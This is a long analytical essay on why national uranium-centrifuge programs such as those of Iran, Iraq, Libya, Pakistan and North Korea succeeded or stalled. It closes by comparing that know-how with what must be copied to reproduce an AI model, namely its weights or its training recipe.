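The IR-2m went from its first tests to a full cascade in less than three years. The IR-1 had taken 18 years, or 15 counting the cascade that Iran shut down just before finishing it. Iran had far more staff, money and factory equipment by 2009, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference. But foreign help had ended several years earlier, when the Khan network was exposed.

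The IR-6's long wait before production had a political cause. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other governments allowed limited research on advanced centrifuges but barred Iran from using them to stockpile enriched uranium. The IR-6 therefore stayed in small-scale testing for years, largely regardless of whether it worked. Iran began to break the deal's limits in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew.

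Iran's centrifuge program came to depend less on imports. In 2011 a United Nations panel listed goods that the program needed and Iran could not make, and in 2013 Iran was still trying to buy some of them abroad. By 2021 Voûte and Lincy thought these goods were probably no longer choke points, though they added that Iran might still need some specialised equipment from abroad.

They also warn against taking every new model as proof of progress. The figures Iran claims for its machines are nominal, and it may have deployed some of them to satisfy politicians at home or gain leverage in negotiations. The production figures are better evidence. Lincy and Milhollin list the centrifuges that were in production in May 2025 at Iran's two main plants, Natanz and Fordow, and assume an output for each type.

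| Machine | Number in production | Assumed SWU a year each | Total SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 7,248 | 0.8 | about 5,800 |
| IR-2m | 5,394 | 4 | about 21,600 |
| IR-4 | 2,088 | 4 | about 8,400 |
| IR-6 | 1,742 | 6.6 | about 11,500 |
| All | 16,472 | | about 47,200 |

The IR-1 made up 44 percent of these machines but supplied only 12 percent of the capacity. In the summer of 2011, the whole plant at Natanz had produced about 4,400 SWU a year. Iran's total operating capacity was about 16,600 SWU a year in September 2022, according to The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022), and it nearly tripled in less than three years after that.

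These totals depend on the assumed outputs. Lincy and Milhollin base their IR-6 figure on a calculation of what the machines at Fordow must have achieved in 2022 to supply other cascades there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* gives about 5.25 SWU as the better estimate and says breakage may lower the average further. Using 5.25 SWU would reduce the total by only about 5 percent. Even if all the advanced machines had half the assumed output, they would still have supplied more than three times as much as the IR-1s.

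Montgomery quotes Khan's remark that his Iranian and Libyan customers "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". The remark helped Khan defend himself, since it made the sales seem harmless. It described Iran fairly in the early 1990s, but by 2025 it was badly out of date.

### Bombing as a test of skill

Voûte and Lincy wrote in 2021 that no agreement could reverse what Iran had learned. Israel has since tried force, attacking Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Before the strikes, Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges installed, some 14,700 of them advanced, according to an analysis by Albright's institute reported by Iran International. The attacks destroyed the pilot plant at Natanz, extensively damaged the underground halls there, and did very significant damage at Fordow. Iranian officials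 said afterwards that the damage had stopped uranium enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

If skill rests mainly with people, Iran should be able to rebuild much faster than it built the first time, once it has tools, materials and somewhere safe to work. Its recovery from an earlier, smaller loss fits this expectation. In July 2020, an explosion wrecked Iran's main centrifuge assembly workshop. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) reports that an interim workshop opened in April 2021, while work continued at an underground replacement. Capacity then grew faster than ever. But Iran had lost only one workshop and still had its staff and other factories.

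In June 2025 Israel also killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. It is unclear how many of them knew how to make centrifuges. Iraq had been shorter of skilled technicians than of senior scientists, but Iran's workforce had made more than 20,000 centrifuges and must have included many such technicians. Killing a few leaders would not remove the technicians' knowledge, though it could still harm the program if those leaders coordinated the workshops and decided which parts were good enough. Sims's view that such judgment belongs to organisations implies that scattering a workforce may do more damage than one would expect from the number of deaths.

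Iran's top nuclear negotiator said that the program "can never be destroyed", according to a headline in the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). He would have had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

The best physical evidence is satellite imagery, which is ambiguous. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, published five months after the strikes, describes continuing activity at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex linked to the enrichment program. It calls the site a possible place for Iran to make parts, assemble machines and enrich uranium again. In February 2026, inspectors reported regular, unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Clearing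 rubble or recovering stored uranium would look much the same from above as preparing to rebuild.

On 28 February 2026, the day after that report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, so the test no longer had a clear starting point. In early March the IAEA saw damage in satellite pictures, including to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. A long pause in enrichment after two rounds of bombing need not mean that Iran has forgotten how to make centrifuges, because its leaders may see no point in building a plant they expect to be bombed.

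### What inspectors could not see in late 2026

The IAEA could no longer monitor Iran's centrifuge manufacture long before the first strikes. Its inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make parts and assemble and test machines, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In October 2021 they asked twice to enter a workshop that made rotor tubes and bellows, but Iran did not let them in (IAEA, 2021). Iran allowed some cameras back into the workshops in May 2023 but kept the recordings.

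| What inspectors need to know | What they last knew |
|---|---|
| How many centrifuges and spare parts Iran has made | Nothing reliable since February 2021 |
| Whether Iran is making or assembling centrifuges now | Nothing reliable since February 2021 |
| The state of the machines at Natanz and Fordow | Their condition before the strikes; only satellite pictures since |
| Where the newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, is and what it holds | Never known; Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the bombing began on the day of the planned inspection |
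| Where the uranium enriched to 60 percent is | An estimated 440.9 kilograms in June 2025; its whereabouts now are unverified |

Little changed during 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in early June but no other declared site. In September France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that Iran had since given the agency no information about its declared facilities (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board the same month that the agency had been unable to do its job at the declared sites (The Jerusalem Post).

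In its next report, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets in June 2025. On 19 November the same four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

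If a new cascade appears, the missing years of workshop records will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether Iran made the machines after the bombing or had stored them beforehand. Only machines made after the bombing would show that the skill to make them had survived.

Iran may also need less of that skill than it once did. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that enriching uranium to 60 percent takes more than 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapon-grade. If Iran can still get at its 60 percent stock, a much smaller plant than Natanz would be enough to finish the enrichment. A workshop with a high reject rate, or a store of centrifuges left over from before the war, might supply the machines for such a plant.

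## Why some national programs succeeded quickly and others did not

Inspectors and journalists have studied Iraq, Libya and Iran more closely than most other centrifuge programs, but the three are not typical. More than a dozen countries have developed centrifuges on their own, some with only a handful of engineers. Researchers who have compared the quick programs with the slow ones disagree about what held the slow ones back. Some blame the choice of machine, while others blame leaders who interfere with their scientists, weak government institutions, or foreign help itself.

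### Kemp's survey of centrifuge programs

Kemp's 2014 study is the broadest comparison of centrifuge programs. According to MIT News, it covered the history of 21 programs and the technical demands of centrifuges, and drew on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp also cites formerly secret American and British government studies that support the same conclusion.

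The abstract refers to twenty countries rather than 21 programs, probably because one country had two. Summaries of the study also differ on how many countries developed centrifuges with little or no help. Nextgov reports that 14 acquired them with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of the 20 built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two figures may describe slightly different groups, since a country can have a small team and still get advice from abroad. Both figures are about two-thirds of the total.

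Kemp studied countries that had developed centrifuges, whether or not they wanted a bomb. The study therefore includes Italy and Sweden, which never built nuclear weapons, and covers a much wider range of governments and industries than a list of suspected bomb-makers would. But it would miss teams that gave up early and left no record, so it may make centrifuges look easier to build than they are.

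A small team could develop a centrifuge, but a plant needed many more people. Staff numbers are available for only a few programs. Australia's began with two people, a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and had three to six researchers during its first three years. Orpet Peixoto, who worked on Brazil's program, remembered a staff of 15 to 20, while José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science secretary, put it at about ten. The program eventually grew to 100 to 150 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005.

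Iran said it had three researchers between 1987 and 1993, about as many as Australia started with, so a small staff can't fully explain Iran's slow start. The Iranians were also working on a much more difficult machine.

Programs that had no outside help could still use outside information. Gernot Zippe's account of the centrifuge he built in Virginia was unclassified, and Mahdi Obeidi said he had obtained a copy for Iraq from an Italian. Many of the countries in Kemp's survey seem to have started with published knowledge and worked out the practical skills for themselves. By contrast, the builders of the laser Collins studied all needed contact with someone who had already made one work. Centrifuge skill evidently did not have to pass from person to person, at least for the simplest machines in countries with competent engineers.

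According to Kemp, the technical barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary engineering caught up. Since then, the hard part has been running a research program, and Kemp names only "Libya, and possibly Iraq" as states whose institutions seem to have held them back.

Iraq had a test centrifuge working about three years after starting work and two years after getting good drawings, which is close to normal for the programs Kemp studied. So its institutions may have done more harm to the rest of its bomb project than to its centrifuge.

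Kemp would still keep export controls, which make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges and pursue other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds that controls force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time solving problems. Controls can therefore delay a program even if they can't stop it, because its engineers have to learn skills a supplier might otherwise have provided.

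### Two years or six

Countries that developed their own subcritical centrifuges took about two years on average, by Kemp's estimate, while Pakistan took six years to complete the P-1, a supercritical design it had copied. More can go wrong with a supercritical machine, and each failure is harder to trace to its cause.

A team that designs its own machine knows why it chose each dimension, so if a rotor fails, the engineers can change the design to suit what their workshop makes well.

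However, the countries differed as well as the machines. Sweden, Italy and Australia had stronger industries than Pakistan had in the 1970s, and would probably have built the P-1 faster. Pakistan had planned a simpler, single-rotor machine, which would have made a better comparison, but it dropped the plan in favour of Khan's design, so nobody knows how long the simpler machine would have taken.

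Home-grown designs are also hard to distinguish from copied ones. Brazil's subcritical carbon-fibre machine appears to have been very similar to the one that Stemmler, Schaab, Busse and Hinze shared with Iraq. The two countries may have had help from the same group of Germans.

Earlier centrifuge experience made little measurable difference. Some countries built an older type of centrifuge, developed by Jesse Beams, before they turned to Zippe's simpler one. Among the programs with firm dates, this experience shortened work on the second machine by an average of only 0.3 months. The margin of error is almost 12 months either way, so the experience could have saved nearly a year, a large part of a two-year project. Iraqi engineers did think that their year with a Beams machine had helped them understand Stemmler's drawings.

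The two years also cover only the development of a centrifuge. Simple machines each deliver little separative work, so a plant needs more of them. If each produces 1 SWU a year, a plant needs about 3,000 to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium annually. A country that chooses the simple design gets a prototype sooner but then has to make thousands of good copies. Iraq never reached that stage, and it took Iran years.

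### Leaders who interfere with scientists

Bomb programs have done worse since 1970, although Kemp finds that centrifuges became easier to build in those years. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts 17 projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to making a bomb.

| Project began | Number | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided in 2013 | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
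| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | about 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 (Iran) | about 17 years |

The decline is probably real. With Iran excluded, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the starting date made no difference. The 17-year average is much less reliable because it comes from only three countries, and South Africa was far quicker than Pakistan or North Korea.

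In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans said that the main cause of the slowdown lay inside the countries themselves, though he agreed that controls and inspections had had some effect in recent years. He does not think the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, explains most of it. The treaty's inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, by which time the later projects were already in trouble. Lack of money doesn't explain the slowdown either. Iraq spent about a billion dollars, and the countries that failed had a higher average income per person than those that succeeded.

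In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans explains the difference using a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and professional customs make it hard for politicians to overrule officials on technical questions. Scientists there control their own work, so they can follow the evidence and report bad news. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one powerful ruler and his circle can intervene wherever they like, and officials expect them to. Such rulers tend to set arbitrary goals and promote flatterers, and the more they want the bomb, the more they interfere. Hymans argues that they unintentionally thwart their own plans.

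China tested a bomb in 1964, only nine years after starting, even though Mao Zedong's government was poor, isolated and highly political. Hymans attributes this apparent exception to the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put technical expertise ahead of political loyalty and described himself as a servant of the experts. The test came three years ahead of schedule and two years before Mao began the Cultural Revolution, which sent many leading scientists to work on farms. China's nuclear submarine project was less well protected and fell far behind.

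This comparison is useful because both projects were in the same country at about the same time, but the machines were different and posed different technical problems. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani points out that China's submarine-launched missile took nearly two more decades after Mao, even though institutions were stronger by then and foreign technology was easier to get. Political interference was therefore probably not the only obstacle.

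Kampani's comments appear in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that the Soviet Union also had a neopatrimonial government but ran the second-fastest bomb project in history. The United States had the fastest, yet it scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Fuhrmann accepts that respect for scientists makes a project efficient. He is less convinced that this respect depends on the type of state, because some dictatorships have left their bomb-makers alone.

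Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismisses motivation too quickly. The Americans were fighting a world war, which must have encouraged them to hurry. Brazil's relations with its neighbours improved, which gave it less reason to continue.

Iraq's centrifuge program fits Hymans's theory less well than its bomb project as a whole does. Kampani dates the capricious management to 1987, when Hussein Kamel took over. The centrifuge work began that year and still progressed at roughly the usual speed, despite impossible deadlines and frightened staff.

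Kampani also asks why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons under the same rulers. Part of the answer may be that enriching uranium demanded more from Iraq's weak industry and small technical workforce. Bad management could still be part of the explanation, because it does more damage to difficult projects, where mistakes are more frequent and harder to diagnose.

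### States too weak to supervise

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compares Iraq and Libya in *Unclear Physics* (2016) and blames weak state institutions for the failure of both programs. She found that the Libyan government could not make its scientists come to work. This is almost the opposite of the political interference that Hymans emphasises, and reducing interference would not have solved it.

Iraq's history offers some support for both accounts. In Kampani's reading, Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they had little to show for it. Their leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, insisted on his own approach to magnetic isotope separation instead of the one the Americans had proved in the 1940s. He also compartmentalized information and discouraged specialists from talking to one another. Saddam's restraint therefore gave autonomy to Jafar but not to the people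 working under him.

Hymans disagrees with this history and describes a long series of distrustful and domineering acts by Iraq's leaders. In both accounts personal rule can damage a program, but the remedies differ. Hymans's account implies that a meddling ruler should step back, while the other implies that a state unable to check whether its scientists are working should supervise them more closely.

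Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks's 2014 article *Making It Personal* examines personalist dictatorships, in which power belongs to one leader rather than to a party or an army. Montgomery cites it, along with Hymans, Braut-Hegghammer and others, for the view that personalist and neopatrimonial regimes pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Military regimes seem to be an exception.

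The failure rate of bomb programs can rise without the work getting any harder if the governments most eager for a bomb are also the worst at building one. This would help reconcile Hymans with Kemp. Many of the governments still trying to build bombs after 1970 were those with the weakest institutions. Well-run countries such as Sweden and Italy learned to make centrifuges and then stopped, so they count among Kemp's successes and don't appear in Hymans's list.

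Kemp and Hymans still disagree about how common the problem is. Kemp expects poor institutions to remain an important barrier for only "a small subset" of future programs, while Hymans thinks they will slow most developing countries. Kemp's more worrying conclusion is about what a competent government could do if it changed its mind about building a bomb. Hymans's prediction is about the governments likely to try, and it would fail if a well-run country began to feel unsafe without a bomb.

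### Whether foreign help speeds a program up

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) gives the conventional view that states spread nuclear weapons by helping one another. It covers sensitive assistance, meaning help with enriching uranium, extracting plutonium or designing weapons. Montgomery, citing the book, counts at least fourteen cases of such help between 1958 and 2002. A buyer that starts with a working design should be able to skip years of experiment.

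Montgomery thinks such transfers have achieved much less than one would expect and can even slow a program. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can get in the way | Example from the Khan network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, better monitoring, sabotage | Khan sells drawings and parts to Iran and Libya |
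| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, low absorptive capacity | Libya takes more than three years to test a ready-made machine |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to fit it | Poor governance, weak motivation, dependence on foreign suppliers | Pakistan revises its enrichment plans to suit Khan's centrifuge |
| Stabilization | Other states contain or reverse its effects | Stronger norms, arms control, confidence-building | Exposure of the network helps governments make deals with Libya and Iran |

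A lack of tacit knowledge is only one obstacle to adopting a foreign centrifuge design. Drawings made for a Dutch factory rely on Dutch suppliers, materials and training, and a buyer may have none of these. A machine shop that could make a simpler centrifuge may be unable to make the one in the drawings.

Montgomery treats the Khan network as the case most likely to prove the conventional view, because it offered designs, parts and advice together. But its customers got incomplete plans and worn parts for a machine that Urenco had abandoned. Even Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure and trained people to use them.

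Common parts also made the customers easier to catch. Once intelligence agencies knew what one buyer had ordered, they could look for the same goods elsewhere. The Americans and British knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they followed a cargo from the factory onto a ship, where they seized it. Knowledge of the shared design later helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's plant. A country that developed its own machine would have given its enemies fewer clues.

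Montgomery is persuasive about the drawbacks of Khan's help, but less persuasive in concluding that it slowed proliferation overall. Whether it did depends on what Khan's customers would have done without him. If Iran had chosen a simple centrifuge in 1987, it might have finished sooner, as Australia's experience suggests. But with three researchers and little government interest, it might equally have done nothing for a decade. Libya had no working centrifuge after a decade with its European adviser, so it is hard to see how Khan could have made its program any slower.

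Selection bias also complicates the comparison. Governments often ask for help because they doubt their own engineers, so recipients would probably do worse than average even if the help were good. Montgomery acknowledges that those seeking assistance are often the least able to use it.

Hymans takes a middle position, arguing that foreign help can greatly speed up a well-managed program, while a badly managed one may waste the help or be harmed by it. Argentina's president Juan Perón put his nuclear hopes in Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, without consulting the competent scientists Argentina already had. A government cannot easily tell a valuable foreign expert from a fraud without advice from competent scientists. Richter announced controlled nuclear fusion in 1951, but he had misread the results of his own experiment, and the affair cost Perón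 the support of Argentina's physicists.

Training abroad can also backfire. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to leading Western laboratories from the early 1950s, and thousands of its scientists and engineers later left for better careers elsewhere. Some who kept working for Yugoslavia opposed the bomb. But Carrigan found that successful nuclear states often sent their scientists abroad to learn. Yugoslavia's experience is consistent with that finding if the result depends on whether the trained people come home and want to do the work. Fuhrmann, however, in the reviews that McAllister and colleagues collected, could think of no other country that fitted the Yugoslav pattern. He believes Iraq, Iran and Libya would have done better with more training.

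Hymans also cites Libya's unopened crates, and quotes an American commission's warning that a state able to buy parts may not be able to assemble them. The warning is sensible, but the crates are a poor example, because Libya never received the rotating parts for the 10,000 P-2 centrifuges.

Montgomery expects 3D printing to run into the same obstacles. Files for printing centrifuge parts would be easy to copy, but the machines require skilled operators, and suppliers already face controls on some of the metal powders. Printed parts also behave differently from machined ones in ways that engineers do not yet fully understand. He therefore thinks advanced nuclear states will benefit more than newcomers.

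### Pakistan and North Korea

Four countries used Khan's designs very differently, which gives a rough test of these theories. According to Voûte and Lincy, Pakistan developed the P-1 from a Dutch centrifuge and the P-2 from a German one.

| Country | What it did with the designs | Where the parts came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Developed the P-1, then the P-2 | Largely from abroad at first | Nuclear weapons |
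| Iran | Made the P-1 in thousands; later replaced it with its own designs | Abroad, then mostly its own factories | Large-scale enrichment, after a long delay |
| Libya | Tested the P-1; ordered 10,000 P-2s | Abroad | No enriched uranium |
| North Korea | Chose the P-2 | Mostly its own factories, probably by 2009 | Enriched uranium for its weapons program |

Pakistan had most of the problems that are supposed to ruin a program. Khan's centrifuge was difficult, the drawings had gaps, and domestic industry could not make all the parts. The uranium program competed with a separate plutonium program, and hardly anybody supervised Khan. Pakistan still succeeded, and after India's nuclear tests in 1998 it detonated six weapons at two sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2015). *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian) uses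 budget documents and satellite images to describe how the country has since expanded its enrichment industry.

Pakistan's main advantages over Libya seem to have been persistence and a strong motive. Its government kept paying through repeated failures, which gave its engineers time to learn. It also faced a much larger neighbour that had tested a nuclear device in 1974, whereas Libya may have wanted its program partly as a bargaining chip. Khan got the drawings while working for a Urenco contractor and may have gained some useful experience there too, though Montgomery writes that the designers' tacit knowledge did not come with the drawings.

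Montgomery argues that North Korea made better choices than Iran or Libya, because it picked the superior P-2 and moved quickly to make the parts at home. It still needed some imports. The dimensions of the aluminium tubes in an early order were revealing, and samples that North Korea later gave the American government carried traces of highly enriched uranium. But once its own factories supplied the parts, other governments had fewer shipments to seize.

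It is less clear that North Korea was fast. McGoldrick writes in *The DPRK Enrichment Program* that North Korea acknowledged a secret enrichment program to the United States in early October 2002. According to a lecture published by ICAS, it then denied having one until April 2009, when it announced that it was developing enrichment for a power reactor. If the work had begun by 2002 and North Korea was making most of the parts by 2009, it took about as long as Pakistan's six years, and perhaps longer. Outsiders do not know when the program started or how many machines it broke.

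North Korea also challenges the idea that a difficult design explains most delays. The P-2 drawings showed a steel rotor with bellows, which the Iranian contractor decided his country could not make. North Korea was poorer and more isolated than Iran, but it seems to have made one. Its scientists also seem unlikely to have had much independence, since one family has ruled the country since its foundation. Hymans can count North Korea as a slow success, but his theory does not explain why it succeeded while other badly governed countries failed.

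North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the Khan network's help may have done little to hasten its first bomb. But Montgomery adds that enrichment has no doubt enlarged the country's stockpile since then, which means the network helped it make more bombs.

### What so few cases can show

Kemp's survey and Hymans's list measure success differently. Brazil built working centrifuges with a modest team, so it is a success by Kemp's standard, but Hymans counts it among the failed bomb projects. Montgomery and others think Brazil never had a clear enough motive to build a bomb. If they are right, its lack of a bomb shows little about how well it managed its scientists.

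War and politics cut several other programs short. Iraq's bomb project lasted about a decade, whereas the three successful projects that began after 1970 took an average of 17 years. Iraq's project might have been on course to fail, or it might have been an ordinary slow program that was stopped before it could finish. Statisticians call such a case "censored" because it shows only that the work would have taken more than ten years.

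Hymans rejects speculation about what Iraq's program might have achieved with more time. He argues that Saddam's own ambitions led to the invasion of Kuwait, and that by then Saddam had more or less given up on his nuclear scientists. This is a fair point about Iraq's history, since the same ruler was responsible for both the program and the war that ended it, but it does not show that the engineers were unable to finish. The best evidence about their skill is the centrifuge they had running in 1990.

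There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all used designs from the same source, so a flaw in the P-1 centrifuge affected several countries. Hymans has only nine completed projects since 1970, excluding Iran, and at least five possible explanations for their results: management, industry, motivation, foreign help and outside pressure. Many countries that differ in one of these also differ in others. Each failure has a plausible explanation, but there are too few cases to estimate how much each cause contributed.

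Secrecy makes this worse, because budgets and staff numbers are missing for most centrifuge programs. A slow program may have had incompetent engineers or very few engineers. Technical directors can fill some of the gaps in interviews, but they have reasons to exaggerate their inventiveness and play down foreign help. Kemp interviewed many of them, which could have made some programs look more independent than they were.

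### One failure at several levels

Some of the rival explanations describe the same events in different terms. Libya's slow work on its 20 ready-made P-1 centrifuges is an example.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tacit knowledge | Nobody had shown the engineers how to assemble and run the machine | Time beside Pakistani operators |
| Montgomery | The sellers passed on old machines of a difficult design | A simpler centrifuge |
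| Kemp | Libya did not know how to run a research program | Experienced research managers |
| Hymans | The style of government undermined professional scientists | Leaders who let the engineers decide |
| Braut-Hegghammer | The state was too weak to make its own staff work properly | Stronger institutions |

All five could be true at once. Weak institutions produce bad research managers, who buy an unsuitable machine and fail to arrange proper training for it. The engineers then lack the skill to run it. An investigator in the workshop would see only the last step and might conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was the problem.

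The explanations disagree about how much a good teacher could have helped. If the institutions were at fault, the teaching would have been wasted, because trained staff would have left or stopped coming to work. Libya worked with a European adviser for a decade without success, which suggests that its institutions were at fault, though it is unclear how much the adviser knew.

Management also affects how quickly a team acquires skill. Engineers learn by breaking machines and finding out why they broke, so they need permission to fail, honest records of their failures, and colleagues who stay long enough to remember them. People who are afraid of making mistakes, as Schaab thought the Iraqis were, tend to hide their errors or avoid experiments, so they learn more slowly than equally talented people elsewhere.

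How to interpret a lack of skill therefore depends on the program's age. A team that can't make a good rotor in its first two years may be having the normal difficulties of a new field. If it still can't after ten years of steady work, something has probably kept it from learning. The programs Kemp studied suggest that a competent team could get through the first stage fairly quickly with a simple centrifuge, even without a teacher. Pakistan and Iran took much longer with a harder machine, but they too acquired the skill once their governments had kept enough people working on it.

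## What must be copied to reproduce an AI system

A centrifuge program that obtains drawings still has to turn them into working machines. An AI developer stores both the plans and the finished product as computer files, so the value of a theft or leak depends on which files someone copies.

Most advanced AI systems are built around a large language model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model trillions of tokens, or short pieces of text. The program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Developers then train the model further so it can hold a conversation, write software or carry out long tasks.

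Someone who copies the weights has the finished model. The training recipe is closer to a blueprint, since it consists of the data, code, settings and sequence of steps that produced the weights. Neither gives the copier the ability to invent the next recipe, which a developer needs to keep up with the field.

| What the copier has | What is already in the files | What still takes skill | Hardware |
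|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | The whole model | Serving it efficiently, adapting it, building agents around it | One or a few servers to run a copy; more to adapt it |
| The recipe | Code and settings, sometimes data and logs | Noticing and diagnosing faults in a long training run | From hundreds of chips to a large data center, for weeks or months |
| The ability to invent the next recipe | Papers and records of earlier experiments | Judging what to test, and which results will hold for a larger model | Enough for many experiments as well as the final run |

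### Why weights are not like a blueprint

A copied weights file is identical to the original, and a standard check on both files will show whether even one digit has changed. The copy performs exactly as the original does on the same software and hardware. Someone who copies a rotor drawing still has to make the rotor from metal, and each rotor comes out slightly different.

The closest parallel to an AI model's weights in the centrifuge programs is Libya's 20 ready-made machines, but those were old and difficult to run. Weights don't wear out, and anyone who has the file can run it on as many suitable computers as they can get.

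Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND. They write that a thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs enough computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe. They add that a thief without these could sell the recipe to someone who has them. A recipe may also be worth more than any single model, because its holder can apply it to later models.

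Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models that the team trained and released. The largest has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. One server of the type the team used has eight specialised chips with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run one copy. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reports that training SmolLM3, which has less than 1 percent as many weights as the largest K2 model, took 384 chips nearly a month.

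### What someone with the weights still has to do

Serving a large model efficiently takes engineering. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the latest ones store intermediate results from a conversation in several formats. Standard methods of managing these stored results assume a more uniform format, so DeepSeek had to design its own. A company with millions of customers needs this efficiency, but a small group using the model for one project could tolerate a slower system.

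*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a run in which a team outside DeepSeek adjusted all 284 billion weights of V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's model, on 128 Huawei chips. The run completed its 800 steps without a numerical failure. The training examples came from the model's own outputs, and the main purpose was to check that training stayed stable. The run is therefore good evidence that outsiders can change the weights on different hardware, but only weak evidence that they can improve the model.

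Adapting a model can also go wrong without anyone noticing. While training SmolLM3 to act as an assistant, the Hugging Face team found that its software had deleted every system message from the data. System messages are standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. The team noticed the mistake by chatting with unfinished versions of the model, and recommends doing this because test scores miss such problems.

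An agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. *DeepSeek-V4* warns that some agent software passes tool results to the model as if a user had typed them, which may cause the model to lose its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek recommends switching off extended reasoning in such cases. Someone who missed the warning might build a weaker agent and not know why. The K2 Team found that its largest model had trouble with unfamiliar agent software, and gave it more training to fix this.

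These tasks take skill, but a failed attempt does little damage. An engineer who spoils a model by retraining it still has the original file and can try again the same day, while Libya's engineers could not reuse a rotor they had crashed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that adapting a model and building agents are cheap and simple enough for small teams, or even individuals. A lack of hands-on skill therefore offers little protection once someone has the weights, though it may limit how much they get out of the model.

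### How much of the recipe developers publish

Training a model from someone else's recipe is more like building a centrifuge from drawings, and some developers publish very detailed recipes. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of layers, the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the weights) and many other exact settings. A reader could build the same untrained model but could not repeat its training, because the paper describes the data only in general terms, as more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other text.

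Fully open projects release more. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, comes with all the training data and every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code for each stage.

According to *K2-Horizon*, open releases disclose the methods for producing training data less often than anything else. Developers disagree about how much this matters. Hugging Face ranks careful data selection far above model design. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on what insiders know, says that developers who publish weights still keep their data mixes secret, but doubts that this is very important.

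The K2 Team's results suggest that both could be right. The team predicted that the best and worst of its candidate data mixes would differ by only about two points in average test score. Its largest gains came from new and more varied data, much of it synthetic. A rival could therefore guess the proportions without losing much performance, but would still have to find or make good data.

### Failures in training runs

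Developers who publish a training recipe usually leave out what went wrong while they were developing it. According to *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, a summary of a lecture by Tunstall, a co-author of the Hugging Face guide, most of the important decisions never appear in the final paper. The guide is unusual because it describes four failures that interrupted SmolLM3's training, even though smaller trial runs had gone well.

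| What went wrong | How the team found the cause | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Training slowed sharply within hours | The slow periods matched delays in reading data; the storage system was removing files the run still needed | Copied the data to every server and kept a spare server ready |
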